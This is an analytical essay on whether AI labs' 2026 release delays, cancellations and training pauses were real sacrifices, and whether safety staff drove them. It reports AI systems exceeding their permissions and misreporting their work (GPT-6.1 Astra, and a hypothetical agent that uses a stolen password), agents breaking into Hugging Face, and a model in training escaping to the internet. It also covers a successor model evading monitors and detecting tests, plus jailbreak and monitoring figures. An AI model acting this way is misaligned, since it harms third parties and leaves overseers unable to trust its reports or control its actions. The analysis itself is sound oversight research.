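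The three-week delay required little sacrifice from OpenAI. The company was giving the model away, so it lost no direct sales. The delay mainly took researchers' time and computing power, and made some developers impatient. A finding that the model was too dangerous could have led to a larger sacrifice, but the study cleared it for release. Altman announced the delay, and his statements at the time don't show whether the researchers had asked for it.

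### Telling caution from unreadiness

Most of these accounts come from people who benefit from looking careful, but companies can also have reason to understate their caution. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to appeal to investors, who might not welcome costly restraint. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's leaders may believe both accounts, but neither is a reliable guide to what the company gave up by delaying a release.

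After leaving Google, Shazeer and De Freitas founded a company on the idea that Google had been too timid, so they benefited if people thought LaMDA had been ready. Google's spokesman had an interest in people thinking it hadn't been, because holding back an unready prototype would embarrass the company less than missing a market.

Even an honest executive may find it hard to tell whether a release was held back out of caution or because the product was not ready. A chatbot that invents facts is both unsafe and a poor product, and one team may be fixing both problems at once. If the work takes six months, the company can truthfully say that it spent six months on safety, even though it would have needed five of them anyway to make the product worth selling.

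To measure a delay, we need to know when the developer would have released the model if nobody had worried about harm:

delay due to caution = actual release date − release date without the safety concern

When a developer holds back a release, usually only the actual release date is public, not the date it would otherwise have chosen. Nobody has published that earlier date for Claude in 2022. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed both the old and new dates when it postponed the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported.

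An internal launch plan from August 2022 could show when the developer originally intended to release the model. Suppose the plan set a public launch for 1 October, and a separate engineering schedule estimated when the servers, billing and abuse monitoring would be ready. Depending on that estimate, the delay until the release on 14 March 2023 could be due to safety work or to unfinished engineering.

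| When the product would have been ready | Earliest launch without the safety concern | Delay due to caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2022 | 1 October 2022 | 164 days |
| 15 January 2023 | 15 January 2023 | 58 days |
| 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | None |

In the last row, even if Amodei sincerely remembers deciding against a summer release, Anthropic would have given up nothing, because it couldn't have launched sooner.

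The plan would show how long caution delayed Claude, but not whether staff caused the delay. Showing that would take something like an email in which Amodei approved the October date, a later memo from a safety researcher asking him to reconsider, and then his cancellation. If he wrote his own note about starting a race before the memo, the credit would be his. The best evidence would be documents that weren't written to impress anyone, such as an order for enough rented computing power to serve the public from October and the message cancelling it.

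## Releases restricted or cancelled in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, cancelling a plan to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Astra's intended launch month is public, but nobody outside Anthropic knows when the company would have launched the first Claude if it hadn't been worried about harm. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model to some customers while keeping all or part of it from others. Restricting a release this way usually costs less than cancelling it, because the developer can still earn money from the customers it lets in.

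### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Amodei later included the delay to Mythos in his list of costly choices the company had made for safety. Anthropic may also have acted partly out of fear of regulators. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Mythos's capabilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon had affirmed a ban on it. The restriction may have come before the scrutiny, since Anthropic presumably knew what Mythos could do before regulators did. But a company that expects scrutiny can also limit a release to avoid worse trouble, which would offset part of the restriction's cost.

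Amodei's list is an executive's defence of his own company, and it isn't evidence that employees had to talk anyone into the restriction. The same is true of a September 2026 statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he benefits from showing that companies already restrain themselves.

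### GPT-6 Astra's cyber restrictions

OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra, which it released that month, was its first model at the Critical danger level of its safety framework. Critical is above High, the level OpenAI had considered for gpt-oss in 2025. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal.

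Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Information about those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

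The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested these safeguards. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

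OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also set the models very hard hacking exercises, with the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol tried to break into those systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch that it monitored all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, at "significant compute cost". It gave no figure, so the overhead can't be compared with that of Anthropic's classifiers.

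The monitoring also interrupts harmless work. OpenAI warned that it might stop tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long tasks run by agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flagged one step in a thousand, independently of the others, it would interrupt about 18 per cent of tasks with 200 steps. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in software that another company has built on Astra, the task stops.

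The Critical rating also helped OpenAI promote Astra, which it claimed on launch day surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models and came close to artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to avoid another embarrassment after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. But it tightened the restrictions when it released the next version of Astra in November, whereas a company that wanted only publicity could have relaxed them once the headlines had passed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval.

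None of this shows that safety staff had to overcome resistance. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* quotes Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, telling reporters that "safety has to become our top priority" at this level of capability. If he meant it, the safety team had a powerful ally. The framework also made it harder for OpenAI to release the model without extra protection. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were probably a material cost, but very little evidence shows what the company would have done without internal advocacy.

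### What went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have succeeded GPT-6 Astra after only a month or two. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit. But Jain also said it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The *Journal* didn't specify which ones, as the Free Press Journal pointed out. Testing showed that the model was more deceptive: it didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, and tried to use outside tools even when that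 could be unsafe.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's billing software, and the agent finds that it isn't allowed to open the customer database. Instead of giving up, a persistent agent may find a colleague's password, use it, fix the fault and report only that the software now works. The user would be pleased and wouldn't know about the break-in.

Jain described the decision in similar terms: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

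The same training may well have produced both. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models also get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions.

If so, OpenAI couldn't remove the fault and keep the improvement, at least not by October. It had to give up a more persistent agent that customers would probably have paid for, which is better evidence of a gross cost than withholding a model that was worse in every way would be.

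### Whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it

News outlets disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR reported a delay, while most others reported that OpenAI had shelved or scrapped the model. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a new version, released nearly two months after the company scrapped an update. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that GPT-6.1 Astra had been delayed because it needed more time to meet the company's internal safety standards.

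Both descriptions can be right. Customers seem to have gone straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*, for example, compares the new model's price with that of GPT-6 Astra, which it treats as the previous version. So OpenAI cancelled version 6.1 of Astra but only delayed the improvement customers were waiting for. Whether it repaired the same model or started from a different one, an October launch would have come 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra did.

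It wasn't clear that the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had fixed every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary of the results, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents' work, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI had also adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, after finding that it was less resistant to jailbreaks.

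Perhaps the omissions were rarer or less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have accepted in November something it had refused in September. A pessimist would suspect the second explanation, because OpenAI released the model days before Anthropic's stock market debut, when the company had a strong reason to look competitive. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to settle this. Even those scores might mislead, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

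### What the lost weeks cost

OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, so it lost only the extra business a better version would have brought in. There is no public estimate of that. If the upgrade had been worth $100 million a month, a wait of 17 to 47 days would have cost about $57 million to $157 million. OpenAI would also have lost some business if customers had switched to Anthropic in the meantime and stayed there.

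Webtekno reports that OpenAI upgraded Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation. Having a new model to offer would have limited the loss from the cancellation if many customers found Sol good enough. In the next generation, Sol came within half a point of Astra on a programming test at roughly a fifth of the cost.

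OpenAI's November releases are evidence against a commercial explanation for the cancellation, which the upgrade to Sol suggests. If GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as good as GPT-6.1 Astra and much cheaper to run, OpenAI may have decided that the larger model wasn't worth selling. A chip shortage would have strengthened this motive, particularly since monitors added to the cost of running Astra. But in November OpenAI released new versions of both models together and recommended Astra for the hardest projects, so it evidently still thought some customers wanted the more expensive model. It also cut Astra's price by 20 per cent, which would be odd if it was trying to reduce demand for its chips.

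A developer can also use a model it doesn't sell. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Such results advertise a company's research, and the same models can help its own engineers. OpenAI may also have benefited from GPT-6.1 Astra, if only by learning from its failures. The net cost of withholding a model is therefore lower than the lost sales. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the public may also benefit less than the lost sales suggest.

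### Commercial reasons to hold it back

OpenAI had a business reason to be careful that autumn. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it had disclosed that one of its models had accessed an Australian health database and that its agents had probed government websites without permission. Another incident, with a model used by paying customers, could have brought lawsuits and new rules. If a serious incident would cost OpenAI $5 billion and skipping the launch would cost it $100 million, the cancellation would pay for itself if the model raised the chance of an incident by at least 2 percentage points. An agent that ignores the limits of its task and doesn't always admit it could easily raise the chance by that much.

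The lower legal risk reduces the net cost only if the executives thought the danger was large enough, and they would have relied on the safety team for that estimate. A company that underestimates the risk will count only the $100 million. So safety staff can sometimes win an expensive safeguard by showing executives that going without it has a cost they had overlooked. If that happened here, the staff changed the outcome but didn't get OpenAI to accept a net cost.

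Politics may also have influenced OpenAI. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet Donald Trump, as NPR noted, and technology companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models. A cancelled launch would have been useful evidence that OpenAI could regulate itself. But OpenAI didn't fully control the timing, since it confirmed the news only after the *Journal* had published.

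The publicity objection is weaker here than it was for GPT-2 or for Astra's Critical rating, because OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and gave unreliable accounts of its work. Few businesses would want that in a product they were about to trust with their files and accounts. The announcement also came the day before a conference for software developers, the people most likely to build on the model, so the timing can't have been planned as marketing.

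OpenAI's finances don't make clear whether it had more to gain from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra or from dropping it. Bloomberg reported in November that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year. Investors would have liked a new product in October but disliked a scandal. If OpenAI had already postponed the listing when it dropped the model, it was under less pressure to show them quick growth.

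Finally, the model may just have been a bad product. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, found it peculiar that people were debating the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. On this view, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was ordinary quality control, and a company with no safety team might have done the same.

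The comparison fits the inaccurate reports better than it fits the rest of the model's behaviour. Customers would soon notice that they couldn't trust an agent's account of its work. But when an agent exceeds its permissions, the harm may fall on someone else, such as the owner of a website it breaks into, and the customer may be happy with the result. A developer has less commercial reason to fix that fault, so a safety team is most likely to have made a difference there.

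### Whether researchers changed the decision

There is more evidence here than in the earlier cases that employees prompted the decision. NPR reported that OpenAI was delaying the model because of security concerns "voiced by its researchers". NDTV Profit, citing the *Journal*, wrote that the company abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing. Jain, who works on safety, explained the decision publicly.

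The public reports don't show whether the researchers who flagged the problem had to fight to stop the release. They may have run the planned tests, reported that the model had failed, and found that everyone agreed not to release it. Or they may have argued for weeks with executives who wanted something to show at the conference. The reports don't name anyone who favoured launching, or the person who made the final decision.

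Even in the first story, the researchers contributed something. Without them, OpenAI might not have discovered before October that the model misreported its actions, and it would probably have gone ahead with the release. But any company that tests its products depends on its testers in this way. The case would refute the strong claim only if there were evidence that executives were inclined to launch despite the results, or that they set the release standard as high as they did because safety staff asked them to.

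OpenAI's procedures may have helped the researchers. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before employees could use it. If OpenAI used a similar test for public releases, a poor result would have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra by default.

Mills gives some reason to think that executives do need persuading. She spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson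 responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

If these employees are right about their executives, it is more likely that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra under pressure from its staff. But Mills's sources, from inside and outside two companies, were anonymous and were describing a general mood nearly two months later. People who want their employer to stop training models altogether will also find its executives complacent even if the company cancels an occasional launch.

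Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision in September but said that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such choices, and that the choices shouldn't depend on a voluntary process. His concern was public safety, but the same information would also clarify the role of OpenAI's researchers. If OpenAI published the two failed evaluations, the pass marks it had set beforehand and the names of those who could have overruled the results, outsiders could tell whether the researchers had persuaded the company to act or had only reported the test results.

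## Training paused or delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed training in 2026. A developer that stops training has to wait for the model itself, whereas OpenAI still had a finished model that its staff could use and learn from when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

| When | Developer | What it stopped or postponed | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (RL) to prepare models for release | Two weeks | A break-in by its agents, and Astra's hacking ability |
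| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | At least ten days | The same |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
| Summer | Anthropic | The riskier parts of its RL | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

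### Why stopping training costs more than filtering a product

A pause in training can leave a developer paying for chips it isn't using. A filter makes a product more expensive to run and drives away some customers, but the product stays on sale. Suppose the imaginary developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference also spends $1 billion a year on training chips. Leaving those chips idle for six weeks would waste about $115 million. Over the same period, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost the developer $27 million, and the 2026 version a little over $1 million.

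Few developers that pause training would leave the chips idle, since they can also use them for smaller experiments, safety tests or paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position can sell some of the capacity that a pause frees up. Diverting chips therefore costs less than idling them, but still costs something, because the developer presumably thought training was the better use.

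The larger drawback is usually that the next model comes out later. Pretraining comes first, then RL, then testing, so a pretraining run that starts six weeks late delays everything after it unless staff can speed up a later stage. A pause in RL leaves less time to catch up because the model is closer to release. The delay can also carry over to later models, because developers now use each model to help build the next. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called this practice the main reason that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

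Any delay hurts a developer more if its rivals carry on. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though the companies might have found it hard to agree on one.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused RL, the training that prepares a model for release, for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold. It cited its agents' unrequested break-in at Hugging Face in July and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources to safety in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

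Greg Brockman later said that OpenAI had also paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for safety monitoring during development at 20 per cent. An extra 20 per cent on all of the imaginary developer's training would cost $200 million a year, whereas leaving every training chip idle for two weeks would cost $38 million. The monitoring could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the August pause did.

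The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any other use of them with outside tools. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI continued launching products during the halt, and upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, on 29 September.

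Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. They gave the example while arguing for common safety standards, which would stop careful companies from losing ground to faster ones, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In Carlsmith's example, this kind of uncertainty can make both countries rush.

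OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to stop, because a second escape so soon after the first would have looked reckless in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Concern about lawsuits alone might have led executives to halt training for at least a few days.

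It is harder to tell whether staff made the pauses longer or broader. Siddiqui linked the company's more cautious mood to resignations and warnings from former researchers, as well as to the security incidents. But the effects of an incident and a staff campaign are hard to separate when both encourage caution at the same time, and OpenAI's announcements don't mention anyone arguing for a shorter pause.

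By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had replaced the halt with permanent controls. IT之家 reports that the company no longer connects frontier training environments to the live internet, and that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which it acknowledged would slow releases. It had made a similar proposal in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries.

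Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted on 24 November that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had suspended releases in general. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier.

### Anthropic's measures over the summer

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests, some while running without their usual safeguards against hacking. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks. The rest of the training could continue, so the pause was probably a much smaller sacrifice than a full halt.

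Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic gave up the features the 150 engineers would have built, but it would have paid them anyway ($75 million a year, if each costs $500,000).

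Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. Without this requirement, impatient managers might have asked for their engineers back as soon as press coverage faded. If the safety team could set the criteria, it had real power over the company's product schedule.

Fortune (2026) reported that the transfers began in April. The Hugging Face break-in happened three months later, so the first transfers can't have been a response to it.

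### Amodei's November essay

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced a larger set of measures. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that it needed better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes his promise to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

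The delay may be longer than six weeks, because 1 January is six weeks after 20 November and Anthropic may have planned to start before 20 November. If it had planned to start on 2 November, for example, waiting until January would mean a delay of at least eight and a half weeks.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The delay reduces the amount of work lost to these transfers, because pretraining researchers have less to do while a run is on hold. But a senior researcher who spends six months on security still has less time to design the model after next.

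Much of the security work aims to prevent theft. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar clusters. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. To improve alignment, it is revising its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, it now assesses whether the advance would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

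Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Because those models already exist, postponing their release reduces Anthropic's sales now, whereas the pretraining delay will mostly reduce sales later.

Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

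If Anthropic trained four such models a year, its capabilities researchers would go without the newest one for 56 days in total. They could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the difference between the two. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry, which would burden developers much more than the rule Anthropic adopted for itself. At four models a year, a 90-day wait would cover 360 days, and researchers would nearly always be working one generation behind.

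Amodei still rejects a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

### Delay before an incident and delay after one

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining proactively, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He stressed that the delay wasn't due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's own over the summer followed incidents.

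An incident gives a company commercial reasons to stop, as it did OpenAI. Without one, those reasons are weaker, so a delay of the same length is more likely to be a real concession.

However, other developers' incidents can influence a company that hasn't had a new one. In his September essay, Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. The November delay could be proactive in his sense and still have been heavily influenced by what happened at OpenAI.

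The decision to move the run also seems to owe a lot to Amodei. He had argued publicly for slower development since September, so staff probably didn't have to win him over. Employees had pressed for it too, including in an open letter, but the essay doesn't say who first proposed moving the run.

### How much six weeks is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a six-week delay is worth

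15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

Leads at the frontier are short, so even a small difference between two models can matter. Epoch AI puts the median time at the top of its index at about seven weeks, and a six-week delay could use up most of that. Amodei similarly called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

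The 1.7-point figure could be too low for Anthropic, because a developer that is progressing faster gives up more progress in six weeks. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

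But the estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that Anthropic makes up none of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Researchers can use small models to find a better way to train the large one, which then gets more out of the same computing power. If this recovered two of the six weeks, the loss would fall to about 1.2 points.

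Pauses at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, further reduce the competitive disadvantage of Anthropic's delay. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, a total of 25 days. These pauses affected a different stage of training, so they don't cancel out Anthropic's delay, but they slowed OpenAI too.

### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, so investors could react to the essay. ABC News reported that the shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45. If investors had expected the delay to damage the company badly, we might have expected the shares to fall. Some may have thought the delay made a ruinous accident less likely.

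This is weak evidence about net cost, because other news also moves prices. On the same day, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which is the basis of two major encryption standards. Investors could easily have cared more about that than about six weeks of pretraining.

The shares were also swinging widely before the essay came out. According to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Anthropic had priced them at $83, and they fell to $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24 per cent in a few days, to $91.88. If the delay took 2 or 3 per cent off the company's value, nobody could detect it among movements of that size.

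### Whether the delay was real

The most serious doubt is whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November without the delay. Developers don't pretrain large models continuously. When a run ends, they may need the same chips and researchers for later stages of training. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether this was safety-washing, meaning Anthropic had presented a natural gap between runs as a sacrifice. If its chips would have been busy with other training until January, Anthropic gave up little or nothing by delaying.

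Another reader replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were actually racing ahead. This is plausible, since insiders had just talked to Mills. But whistleblowers are more likely to expose a lie than a flattering description of something true. If Anthropic had tentatively scheduled a November start that its engineers doubted they could meet, Amodei could truthfully say that he had postponed it.

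A third reader pointed out that besides delaying one run, Anthropic was moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which a natural gap between runs doesn't explain as easily. The company might lend pretraining staff to other teams during such a gap, but it would have less reason to move people from RL and inference, who would be busy with the models it had already pretrained.

The timing also made some people suspicious. A commenter noted that the six weeks would end close to the start of the new Congress. Amodei was asking for legislation and presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the rules he proposed. If the measures help pass a law that also slows his competitors, Anthropic gets back some of what it gave up.

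Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside experts ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. With that access, an evaluator could compare the October and December training schedules, check what the chips were running in between, and see whether the reassigned researchers had changed jobs.

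In practice, evaluators have had less access than this. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people inside the company for four months. Their job is to assess models and safeguards, so they may never check whether a pause delayed anything.

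The agreements also limit what evaluators can publish. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. An evaluator could probably confirm from computer records that a training run had stopped. But if employees said they had persuaded a reluctant executive to stop it, OpenAI could keep that out of the report unless there was other evidence.

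## How safety staff gain influence, and costly commitments that did not last

If OpenAI's evaluators can't publish an account of an employee persuading an executive to agree to a pause, outsiders have to look elsewhere for signs of internal influence. The companies' governance documents set out who decides what, and a growing number of employees have spoken in public or to reporters. These sources suggest that staff can affect a decision by holding a formal role in it, running the tests that trigger a written rule, leaving or threatening to leave, acting as a group to pressure the company, or finding executives who already agree with them.

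### Formal roles in release decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the strongest formal role. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and oversees whether the policy gets enough resources. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy for the board to approve. A researcher who convinces the officer therefore has the support of someone whose approval the company needs.

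However, the officer may be a company leader rather than a subordinate. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. If a founder refuses to approve a release, the decision was made by an executive with his own views on safety, and staff deserve credit only if they changed his mind.

Karnofsky advised on the policy and reported to the officer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from February 2026, he describes what the officer's role achieved day to day. To make a model resist jailbreaks, engineers have to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff have to answer annoyed customers, judge requests for exemptions, and check that cloud partners run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The officer met them regularly and took part in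 decisions that might weaken the defences. Without this, Karnofsky thinks, some teams would have made the effort and others wouldn't, and the defences would have been weak because so many parts have to work at once.

On this account, safety staff had much of their influence after the company decided to adopt the safeguard. That later influence still affects how much the company gives up, because a finished classifier annoys more customers and uses more computing power than a half-finished one.

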